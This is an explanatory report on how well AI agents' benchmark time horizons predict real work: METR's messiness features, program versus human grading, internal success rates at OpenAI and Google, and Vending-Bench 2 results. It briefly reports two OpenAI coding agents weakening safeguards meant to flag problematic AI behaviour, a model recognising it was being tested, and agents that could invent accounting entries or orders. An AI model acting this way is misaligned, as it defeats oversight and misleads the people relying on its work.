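Work has a clear success signal when information available during or soon after it shows whether it is going well. The shop's books have one, because an accountant who checks them can tell the owner within a week whether the agent got March right. The buying plan hardly has one, because the owner can't judge it until the December stock runs out too early or sits on the shelf until spring. Even then, the weather or a rival's sale may explain the result better than the plan does.

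METR's tasks are mostly like the books. Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real work. A program scores every task, which rules out a lot of open-ended work. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. It seldom has to ration anything, and a single mistake seldom ruins its chances. Its surroundings mostly stay the same unless it changes them. The shop differs from the test in all these ways, so the 27-hour horizon probably overstates what an agent could do there. There is fairly good evidence for the direction of this error but poor evidence for its size.

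### Sixteen kinds of mess

To study the differences, Kwa and colleagues drew up 16 features that they expected to be common in real work and to make tasks harder for agents. Two contractors and a researcher marked each feature as present or absent in every task that takes people a minute or more. A task's messiness is the number of features it has. They fall roughly into four groups, shown here with invented examples from the shop:

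| Group | Feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Costly mistakes | A limited resource | The month's buying budget |
| | No easy way to start again | A refund that has already gone out |
| | Irreversible mistakes | Ordering 1,000 lamps instead of 100 |
| Changing surroundings | Changes that happen even if the agent does nothing | Stock falls while the agent writes a product page |
| | Real-time coordination | Agreeing a delivery slot with a courier and a warehouse at once |
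| | Opponents who exploit weaknesses | Customers who make false claims for refunds |
| | Effects with unclear causes | Lamp sales fall in the week the agent raises the price and a rival holds a sale |
| Unclear success | Scoring that isn't fully automatic | Whether a reply calmed an angry customer |
| | Unstated scoring rules | How much cash to keep back, given the risk of running out of stock |
| | Implicit requirements | A product page that lists every detail but doesn't help anyone choose |
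| | No means provided to check the answer | A September plan for December's sales |
| Unprepared work | A real-life source | Every task in the shop |
| | Information to find out | Why a supplier's deliveries keep arriving late |
| | A novel situation | The shop's first product recall |
| | Changing its own tools | Writing a program to send itself stock alerts |
| | Improving itself | Training itself to do most of its work better (rare in a shop) |

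Marking these features takes judgement. For example, a task has irreversible mistakes if a fairly weak newcomer with the right background would have more than a one-in-five chance of permanently lowering their attainable score in the first half of their time on it, and whoever marks the task has to estimate that chance.

The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so some ordinary professional work is messier than any task they tested.

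### Lower success but similar progress

For each task, Kwa and colleagues compared the agents' actual success rate with the rate predicted from how long the task takes humans. Each additional messiness feature lowered success by about 8%, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that task length did not explain. The paper measures the shortfall in percentage points in one place and as a share of the predicted rate in another, so the 8% could mean either. The models in this comparison date from 2023 to early 2025, so it does not cover current agents.

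Agents improved at messy tasks about as fast as at tidy ones. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. Success rates in the messier half showed no sign of levelling off.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's headline result should have been that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. His reason is that METR itself describes messiness as capturing how its tasks differ from hard real-world ones. METR puts more weight on the parallel trends in the two halves, which suggest that models are worse at messy work but improving at it just as fast.

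An employer deciding today has reason to agree with Witkin, because the current level matters more to them than the growth rate. But the comparison at equal length is fairer, because the 30% doesn't measure the effect of messiness alone. Messier tasks also tend to take longer, and very few short tasks are messy, so agents would have done worse on the messier half even if messiness made no difference.

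The parallel trend is also hard to interpret, because equal gains in percentage points can be unequal gains in horizon. On a logistic curve with the slope used for the shop, a 40-point gain from 5% success to 45% takes 4.6 doublings of an agent's horizon, but one from 30% to 70% takes only 2.8. Agents' horizon on messy tasks may therefore have been catching up with their horizon on less messy ones.

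Witkin doesn't trust the trend in any case. He could check 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks that METR took from its main task collection, and 21 of those 35 contained tasks or solutions that were already public. Models may have seen these in training. If they did, and the public tasks are also the tidier ones, memorised answers explain part of the apparent effect of mess.

A bigger problem for the shop is that a program also scored the messy tasks. The parallel trend shows that agents were getting better at messy work with a clear-cut grade, but it provides little evidence about work that no program can grade. Much of the shop's mess comes from such work.

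### Grading by programs and by people

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared two ways of grading the same work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent succeeded 38% of the time under algorithmic scoring, in which a program ran tests that the developers had written and the agent hadn't seen. METR then reviewed 15 attempts holistically, with a person judging whether the work was usable as a whole, and found none ready for the project to adopt.

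The 38% is close to the expected result for a horizon of about an hour on tasks that averaged 1.3 hours. So the tasks were no harder than METR's usual ones when a program graded them.

The result of none out of 15 is less damning than it sounds, because 11 of the 15 had also failed the tests. The two methods gave different results only for the other four. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't work properly even though it had passed the tests. Even if reviewers accepted half of all work that passed the tests, they would reject four in a row one time in sixteen. METR also estimated that a person could make these four usable in 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the work took the original developers, so an agent's work can fail a holistic review and still save somebody time.

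METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger study with better graders. It used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark made from real fixes to open-source software. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were.

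METR made that allowance by also giving the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the test results on average.

The 68% shows how noisy holistic scoring can be, and the noise depends a lot on who does the scoring. When Kwa and colleagues had people grade changes to METR's own code, different maintainers' scores correlated at around 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors. The best person to grade the shop agent's emails is therefore someone who knows the shop. The owner could also have that person grade some of the owner's old replies, unlabelled, to see how many they reject.

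Scoring programs also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of a little over a quarter of the benchmark, all problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write such tests to check one particular change, so a different but equally good solution can fail. METR had found this on only one of the 27 problems it checked. An agent's answer can be wrong even when the test is too strict, so the two findings are less contradictory than they look. Still, for some tasks algorithmic scoring makes agents look worse than holistic scoring does.

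METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code, because the agents had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The problems also became less serious from model to model. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had many more changes that passed the tests and failed only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's gains were mostly in code quality.

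The study gives only weak evidence about whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is compatible with no difference or a large one in either direction.

### Judgement tasks in 2026

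In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend more on judgement and matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff found none of the designs useful, so every model scored zero for usefulness. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

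This is the most recent evidence on work without a clear success signal, and it supports the same conclusion as the grading experiments. But it covers very few kinds of work, and because every model scored zero, we can't rank the models or tell how far they are from success. A zero is also weaker evidence when there are fewer attempts. A model whose designs were useful a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of producing ten useless ones in a row. A human result for comparison would make the zero easier to interpret, since METR's staff might reject most designs by people as well.

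Neither task is much like running a shop. A good reply to a customer mostly doesn't need the originality that a useful new evaluation does. The results are more relevant to the buying plan, where someone has to weigh considerations that nobody has ranked.

The two tasks also don't show that progress on judgement has stopped. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents at AI companies were similarly uneven. When progress was easy to verify, as in speeding up a program or finding security flaws, the agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating opponents.

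### Why messy work might be harder for agents

One explanation is that companies train models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, because the program can then supply the reward. This suits coding and mathematics, but it is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links a clear speed-up in several measures of AI progress to the reasoning models that appeared in 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

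If training were the main cause, the gap should widen as companies do more of it, unless the skills carry over to other work. The evidence is inconclusive. AI performance on the messier half of METR's tasks kept pace until May 2025, but programs could score those tasks, and the slower rise in maintainers' acceptance could be noise. METR suggests that AI models could provide rewards for subjective work by judging it. If they can do this well, the gap is less likely to last. The philosophy task is slight evidence that models don't yet judge such work as well as people do, though a judge worse than a person can still be useful for training.

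Another explanation is that agents can't correct their work if they get no sign that it is wrong. Kwa and colleagues found that without tests or an answer-checking script, agents often had trouble telling whether they had succeeded. Two of the hardest tasks for their length asked the agent to work out a hidden function while limiting its queries. In half of the 32 failures by OpenAI's o1 that Kwa and colleagues sorted, the model gave up early and submitted either nonsense or an answer it hadn't checked. This explanation concerns working conditions rather than training, so an employer can act on it.

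Agents may also lack information that an experienced worker has. One issue from METR's own code required adding simple comments to ten files. Maintainers did this in less than five minutes, but the three models that METR tried failed in all 30 attempts. The models knew the programming tools well, in some cases better than the contractors did, but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

Sometimes the agent doesn't look for information that is available. In another task, the instructions mentioned a file that explained how to use a piece of software, but agents typically guessed at the commands and opened the file only after an error message. Similarly, in the 18 tasks from August 2025, the projects discussed everything in public and documented their standards, and the agent still missed many of them. If an agent in a shop guesses the returns policy wrong, it gets no error message,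 and the customer gets the wrong answer.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If the agent lacks context, written standards and a few good examples should help. If it lacks feedback, it should do better with comments and a chance to revise. If neither helps, the agent probably lacks the ability, and the owner may have to wait for a better model. An owner can try the first two remedies on product pages in an afternoon. METR's grading experiments did not vary context and feedback separately, so they can't show how much each contributes.

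### What length leaves unexplained

Kwa and colleagues also looked for patterns in the part of agents' success that task length doesn't predict. When one model did worse on a task than its length suggested, other models tended to as well. These deviations had an average correlation of 0.38 between models, compared with 0.71 for raw success rates. So something besides length makes some tasks harder or easier for models in general.

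Messiness is a plausible explanation for the correlation, but an error in a task's human completion time or a publicly available solution would also tend to shift every model's results on that task in the same direction. We can't separate these effects from messiness using the correlation alone.

The messiness score can't distinguish between the explanations either. It gives all 16 features equal weight, so a limited budget counts as much as having no way to check the answer. Isolating the effect of one feature would require pairs of tasks that differ only in that feature.

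Kwa and colleagues tried something close to this with a task in which the agent had to find a fact in a folder of research papers. The original question included the name of the report to look in. The messier version left out the name and gave the files and folders meaningless names. People took 53 minutes on the messier version instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original, o1 often searched for the exact name "AR report", found nothing because the real name was slightly different, and guessed. In the messier version, it had no name to search for and looked more widely.

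This is only one task and one old model, but it shows that mess can affect people and agents in opposite ways. It also shows that correcting for mess risks double counting, because the mess more than doubled the human time and METR's formula already predicts less success on longer tasks. If a customer message takes ten minutes to handle partly because the shop's order records are muddled, that time already reflects some of the mess, and a separate correction for messy records would count it again.

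The score may also exaggerate the effect of mess for current models. Kwa and colleagues chose its features partly because those features seemed to give the agents of the time trouble, and they expect corrections based on the score to work less well for models released much earlier or later. More than a year and a half has passed since then, and horizons have grown more than tenfold.

In the review from August 2025, problems with documentation, formatting and missing tests were about as common in the four attempts that passed the developers' tests as in the 11 that failed. This also suggests that the agent neglected whatever the task didn't spell out. If general difficulty were the only cause, the attempts that passed should have had fewer of these problems. Four attempts are too few to be sure, though.

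### Scoring the example shop

An owner can still use the 16 features to decide which parts of the role need the most caution. The table below shows one reasonable way to score the shop, with ranges where the score depends on the details.

| Part of the role | Costly mistakes (of 3) | Changing surroundings (of 4) | Unclear success (of 4) | Unprepared work (of 5) | Total (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
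| Reconciling a supplier's account | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Writing a product page | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Answering a customer | 1 | 0–1 | 3–4 | 2 | 6–8 |
| Accounts and buying plan | 1–3 | 1–2 | 4 | 2 | 8–11 |
| Upkeep | 1–3 | 2–4 | 4 | 2–3 | 9–14 |

Reconciling a supplier's account is about as messy as METR's average task, because the two sets of figures either agree or don't. It still gets one point for unclear success because an agent could make them agree by inventing an entry. Customer messages are short and familiar, but they score about twice METR's average, mainly because the owner can't easily tell how well a reply went. Scores for the accounts and buying plan start at the top of METR's range, and upkeep scores above it.

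These scores could be used to correct the agent's success rates, but METR had very few short, messy tasks, so it has almost no data to support the correction for short tasks. Suppose the owner assumes the curve is right for an average task and subtracts 8.1 percentage points for every feature above 3.2. A score of 8 then lowers the chance of success by 39 points. The agent's chance of getting the accounts and buying plan right falls from 70% to 31%, which seems possible. But its success rate on customer messages, which are short tasks, falls from 98.8% to 60%, which would mean 80 failures a month instead of 2.5.

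The two results also require different corrections to the horizon. To get 31% for the accounts and buying plan from the same curve, the owner would have to divide the 27-hour horizon by about 7, while getting 60% for the customer messages would mean dividing it by about 100. If AI keeps improving as fast at messy work as at tidy work, dividing by 7 puts messy work ten months behind, and dividing by 100 puts it two years behind. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gets ratios of 33 and 41 from data on work inside OpenAI and Google, but that work differs from METR's tasks in more ways than mess.

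The scores are more useful for sorting the work. The 94% for reconciling a supplier's account needs no correction for messiness. For product pages and customer messages, the curve's prediction is better treated as an upper limit, and someone who knows the shop should grade a sample. The curve gives no usable estimate for upkeep and the buying plan, because METR fitted it to almost no tasks that messy.

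Splitting a task can help too. Most of the mess in the ten-hour task comes from the buying plan. On their own, the accounts would score perhaps 4 or 5, and an accountant could check them.

Some of the mess is also easy to remove. If the software holds outgoing emails for an hour, the agent can take back a mistake. A program that compares refunds with orders lets it check its answers, and a written rule about how much cash to keep back makes clear how the owner will judge the buying plan. None of these changes shows in September how the stock will sell in December, so the buying plan should be one of the last jobs the owner hands over.

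## Comparing horizons with work delegated inside AI companies

METR picks tasks that it can time and score, whereas researchers at AI companies give agents whatever they need done that day. Records of this work can therefore show how well horizons predict performance in real jobs. Although the researchers know the agents well and the work resembles METR's tasks far more than shopkeeping does, the agents do much worse than METR's figures suggest. On the curve used for the example shop, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would finish 87% of three-hour tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks of about that length without help.

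### How OpenAI counted successes

The first method in OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) used an AI agent to classify whether other agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

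OpenAI's November report, which has the same main title, used an updated method and counted success without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Unassisted success is the right measure to compare with METR's tests, in which agents work alone, but it understates how useful agents are to someone who can step in. If half of the successes on the longer tasks still involved an intervention, 35% unassisted success would mean about 70% success overall. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction, even though its agents finished only about a third of the four-to-eight-hour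 tasks alone.

The September method excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably makes the agents look more successful than they are, because the remaining tasks tend to have clearer success signals. If the November method also excluded them, the true rates are probably lower than those in the table.

Two success rates are enough for a rough horizon. Take each group's middle length, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and put a logistic curve through the October figures. The slope per doubling of task length is

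$$\beta = \ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 0.46$$

This gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, compared with 51 minutes and 13 minutes from the March figures. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The 2.2-hour horizon is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. The 80% horizons are much less reliable, because neither group of tasks had a success rate close to 80%.

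### Watching a training run

Training a large AI model can take weeks, and somebody has to watch for faults. From 1 August to 18 October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports the second figure as a 75% failure rate. Calling it a failure rate is a little unfair, because the 75% can include tasks that agents finished after a person stepped in.

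On the shop's curve, a gap this large between two kinds of equally long tasks would require a 17-fold difference in horizon. Checks on a training run may be shorter than coding tasks, which could explain some of the gap. But doubling a task's length only lowered success from 46% to 35%, so the kind of work probably matters more to an employer than how long it takes.

Monitoring is also the closest thing to upkeep in these figures. Whoever watches a training run has to notice trouble that nobody has pointed out, and often the right action is to leave the run alone. OpenAI's researchers increasingly used agents for this between January and August. Colleagues also reported that agents were very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions, and one team stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements. So agents do some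 of this work well enough for experts to rely on them.

A single success rate doesn't show how well an agent notices problems, though. Suppose an agent checks 100 runs, of which 20 have a fault. If it catches 5 of the faults and raises 6 false alarms, it gets 79 runs right. If it catches 16 faults and raises 17 false alarms, it also gets 79 right, but most owners would much prefer the second result. An agent that reported no faults would score 80%. To judge a monitor, an employer needs to know how many faults it misses and how many false alarms it raises.

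Missed faults are also hard to count. If a training run produces a slightly worse model, people may never trace the problem back to a warning sign in the second week.

A researcher also assigned these checks, having already decided that the run needed watching, and a training run produces a steady stream of measurements to compare with earlier runs. The 79% is therefore better evidence about how an agent would handle the shop's morning review, with its checklist, than about whether it would notice a faulty zip that nobody had listed. The figure also doesn't cover what an agent might do to the monitoring itself. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

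### Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

Google published comparable data with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and Naam compared both companies' results with METR's. At an 80% success rate, he found that benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam also reconstructs a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes from the rough curve above, which is some reassurance that the two calculations describe the same thing.

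Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It says that agents are automating some parts of the work but that people remain involved.

Naam estimates a model's benchmark horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. He converts the ECI score into the horizon METR would be expected to find, then divides that horizon by the internal horizon of the company that uses the model. Ratios of 33 and 41 imply benchmark horizons of about 6.6 and 6.2 hours at 80% success.

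He does the same with *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of very fast AI progress, and gets ratios of 111 and 114. He argues the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

Ratios this large would matter a great deal to the shop, but at least four factors other than the agents may explain part of them.

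### Errors in the benchmark figure

Naam's benchmark horizons are reconstructions, so any error in converting ECI to hours affects his ratios. The error could be large because horizons grow exponentially with ECI, so a small mistake in ECI multiplies or divides the horizon by some factor.

METR's own results give a rough check on Naam's figure of 6.6 hours. The best public models have a time horizon of 27 hours at 50% success. If their 80% horizons are a fifth or a tenth as long, as in the earlier examples, they are 5.4 or 2.7 hours. Naam's figure is higher than both, but not by much. Using these values instead would reduce the 33-fold gap to 27-fold or 13-fold.

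The 133-fold and 177-fold ratios look less reliable. If the 26.7 hours is meant as an 80% horizon, it is five to ten times what METR's results suggest. The figure also describes the best models from any company, so part of those ratios could come from comparing one company's agents with another company's model. The 33-fold and 41-fold ratios don't have that problem because they are based on matched models.

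The 80% level is poorly suited to this comparison because METR's 80% horizons depend heavily on the choice of curve. At 50%, METR's horizon of 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's two groups of tasks.

### Tasks that nobody could finish

Some tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible, for example because the result they want to reproduce was a fluke or the agent has no access to the right machine. These tasks lower the success rate at every length. If a fifth of tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent cannot exceed 80% overall, and its 80% horizon no longer measures its ability.

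The correction is simple if one assumes that the same share $q$ is impossible in both groups. An agent's success rate on the possible tasks is then its overall rate divided by $1-q$. Refitting the October curve gives the following:

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Gap to a 6.6-hour benchmark horizon at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes | 24-fold |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes | 15-fold |
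| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes | 9-fold |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 77 minutes | 5-fold |

(The first row gives 24 rather than Naam's 33 because the rough curve has a slightly longer internal horizon than his.)

Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it. They weaken the argument about growth more. Without a correction, the 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October, which fits Naam's claim that real-world progress is slow. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible in both months, it would rise from 19 to 44 minutes, doubling about every six months. The growth rate depends heavily on the share of impossible tasks, which is unknown, so the slow growth at 80% is weak evidence for Naam's claim.

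The best way to settle this would be to have people attempt a sample of the same tasks. They might fail more often than expected, since METR's human testers met the pass mark in only about half of their attempts at longer tasks.

Removing impossible tasks makes the comparison with METR fairer, but some of these tasks are part of the job an employer needs done. A customer may demand a refund for something they bought from another shop, and a good employee quickly finds that there is no such order and tells them. An agent that spends an hour searching and then invents an order has failed in a way that matters to the employer, even though no refund was possible.

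### Choosing what to delegate

Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI warned that changes in those choices could have affected its results. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) likewise says the rise from 23% to 46% could reflect better models, better task choices or both.

If the rise came only from people choosing better which tasks to delegate, their choices must have changed a lot. Suppose agents complete 60% of one kind of three-hour task and 10% of another, and never improve. For overall success to rise from 23% to 46%, the easier kind would have to grow from 26% to 72% of delegated tasks. That could happen in seven months, but models were improving on fixed tests over the same period, so it is hard to believe that they contributed nothing.

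Selection can also hide progress, because researchers give agents harder work of the same length as the agents get better. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. They may also delegate tasks that agents will probably fail, because trying takes them little effort. In October, the average researcher used agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, and more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. If a researcher starts four agents on a problem and keeps only the best result, the other three attempts could look like failures even though the researcher got what they wanted.

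It isn't clear which of these effects is larger. The most natural assumption is that people avoid delegating work they expect agents to fail at. If so, the internal horizon overestimates the horizon for research work in general, and the real gap with METR is even wider.

Anthropic's measure partly avoids the problem because it covers all of the company's research and development work, weighted by human working time, rather than only the tasks people chose to delegate. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure cannot be converted into a horizon, and it relies partly on ratings by Claude, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's agents would have a smaller gap than OpenAI's.

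### Whose hours, again

The last explanation may be the most important. METR's human times are for skilled people who are new to the work. OpenAI's are estimates, and may be for a researcher who already knows the company's code. Newcomers to METR's code took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If the same were true at OpenAI, 2.2 hours of an insider's time would equal 11 to 40 hours of a newcomer's.

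METR's 27 hours falls within that range. The whole 12-fold gap at 50% could therefore come from measuring human time differently, with no error by METR or OpenAI. At 80%, the same correction would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. The correction depends on whose time the estimates describe, and familiarity may save more or less time on OpenAI's code than on METR's.

Random errors in the estimates would have a smaller effect. If some one-hour tasks end up in the four-to-eight-hour group and some ten-hour tasks in the two-to-four-hour group, the two groups' success rates move closer together, which flattens the curve. If OpenAI's curve had the shop's steeper slope and the same 50% horizon, its 80% horizon would be about 27 minutes instead of 16.

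These corrections overlap, so it would be a mistake to multiply them all together. Mess, missing context and a lack of clear feedback probably explain some of the gap too. Naam's comparison suggests that people who put their own working hours into METR's curve will expect far too much from an agent. A shopkeeper who knows the business well is likely to make this mistake, whichever explanation of the gap turns out to be right. The comparison doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

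### An earlier sign from freelance jobs

OpenAI had found a different kind of mismatch in 2025 with SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork. The jobs had paid $1 million in total and ranged from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features. METR's January note mentioned these jobs, whose price had no correlation with success.

If pay were proportional to hours, the most expensive job would take 640 times as long as the cheapest, a difference of 9.3 doublings. An agent that followed the shop's curve and had a 94% chance of succeeding at the cheapest job would have about a 6% chance of succeeding at the most expensive. Price is a noisy guide to length because clients also pay for urgency or scarce skills, and there may have been few jobs near the top of the range. But noise would normally weaken a correlation, not remove it, so the result is still odd.

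SWE-Lancer is in one way more troubling for horizons than Naam's ratios. If agents' horizons at the shop were 12 times shorter than METR's, the owner could divide METR's figures by 12, but no such correction would work if the length of a job didn't predict success at all. OpenAI's internal results are more encouraging, because in both March and October success fell as tasks got longer.

### A person still holds the role

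To see what the internal figures would mean for the shop, suppose its agent followed OpenAI's October curve. (This stretches the curve well beyond the two to eight hours that it is based on, and research is different from retail.)

| Task in the example shop | Success with a 27-hour horizon | Success on OpenAI's October curve | Monthly failures or interventions on the October curve |
|---|---|---|---|
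| Short (200 a month) | 98.8% | 85% | 31 |
| Medium (20 a month) | 94% | 63% | 7 |
| Long (1 a month) | 70% | 27% | 0.7 |
| All | | | 39 |

The total of 39 failures a month is ten times the 3.9 on the original curve. It is too high if OpenAI's durations are how long tasks take insiders, because the shop's are how long they take a newcomer. But 39 a month is a little over one a day, which might be quite acceptable to an owner who looks in every morning, though not to one who hoped to go away for the summer.

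OpenAI's agents also had help from researchers that the success rates don't measure. A researcher chose each task and decided what to do with the result. If an agent's work had problems, the researcher could fix them before instructing the next agent. This makes the data more like the independent condition in SWE-Milestone than the continuous one. Agents that had to build on earlier agents' uncorrected work would probably succeed less than 46% of the time.

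High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August. Deciding to drop a project takes one sentence, while writing its code takes thousands of lines, so this measure would make planning look small even if agents did a lot of it. The interviews in the November report are more informative. Researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

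The researchers find the agents valuable. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. That would still leave 60% of the team in place, and the survey had no question about whether the agents could work without any people on the team.

Anthropic describes Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken data pipeline, then asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Claude did all of the repair, so this could count as an unassisted success. But the engineer was still responsible for the pipeline, and would have had to deal with it if the fix had failed a week later.

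## Comparing horizons with results from agents that run businesses

In a few experiments, an agent gets a small business and some money and decides for itself what to work on, whereas OpenAI's researchers made that choice for their agents. The agent has to notice when stock is low, remember what it has ordered and decide which emails matter, so these experiments test the upkeep that METR's tasks leave out. They also allow a direct check on time horizons. If horizons predict competence in a role, models with longer horizons should run their businesses better.

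### A year at a simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), AI models ran a simulated vending machine. They had to keep products in stock, place orders, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each task was simple, but a run took more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot their orders, or went off on long tangents from which they rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to when the model's context filled up, so running out of memory probably did not cause them.

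Those models are now old, and Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has replaced it with a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and collects the cash. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days and lose the business soon afterwards.

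Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods. Honest ones also bargain, deliveries arrive late, good suppliers go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. A run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the software trims the context to about 69,000 tokens. The agent therefore needs its note and reminder tools to keep track of promises it made months earlier.

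The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, usually averaged over five runs. Here are some of the results up to mid-November. The Gemini and Fable 5.2 figures come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, and the others from Andon Labs.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 |
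| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | $8,018 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | $5,422 |

All of these agents made money, which no model did reliably in the original test. But the best agent made about a quarter of what a strong human strategy could earn, which Andon Labs estimates at about $63,000, according to Epoch AI. That estimate doesn't show what an ordinary shopkeeper would earn in the simulation.

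Results also vary between runs. In the September top ten, the margins Andon Labs reported ranged from 5% of the average balance for GPT-5.6 Terra to 19% for Opus 5, which averaged $11,182 plus or minus $2,094. Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 were only $245 apart, so their order means little. These balances are averages of five one-year runs, and an owner would get only one. If the margins are standard errors, a single year with Opus 5 would typically end about $4,700 above or below its average.

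### How agents lose money and how they keep it

Andon Labs reports that the best agents all used their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and got good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Steady tool use is the kind of coherence the test was meant to measure, while bargaining is a more ordinary commercial skill that an agent could lack even if it never lost track of anything.

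Fable 5.2 had trouble with both. 新智元 reports that it placed only small orders, missing the wholesale discounts, bargained so weakly that it paid 40% more for the same goods, and didn't remember things well. It also knew it was in a test. It recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap, and it thought customer complaints were exam questions. It was partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers and sudden refund demands. According to Andon Labs, its reluctance to take risks explains only part of the poor result.

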